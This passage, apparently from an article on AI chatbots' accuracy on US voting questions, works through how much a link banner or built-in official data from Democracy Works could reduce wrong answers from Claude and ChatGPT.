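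Suppose that Claude is wrong on one voting question in three and that everyone who follows the banner finds the right answer. Then 70% of the people who got a wrong answer would have to follow the banner to reduce the share left with a wrong answer to ChatGPT's one in ten. If only 1% did, the share would fall from 33.3% to 33.0%. These figures include all wrong answers, although fewer than half of those in the October sample could have misled a voter.

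Putting the official information into the answer, as OpenAI began to do, avoids this problem because the user doesn't have to click anything. OpenAI announced that its Democracy Works data was live on 20 October, less than a week before Gardner published the results, so the October sample may not reflect much of its effect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use Democracy Works, so a mistake in its data could appear in all three companies' products, and a voter who compared them would see the same wrong answer in each. The links to state election offices would then be the voter's best chance of finding the mistake.
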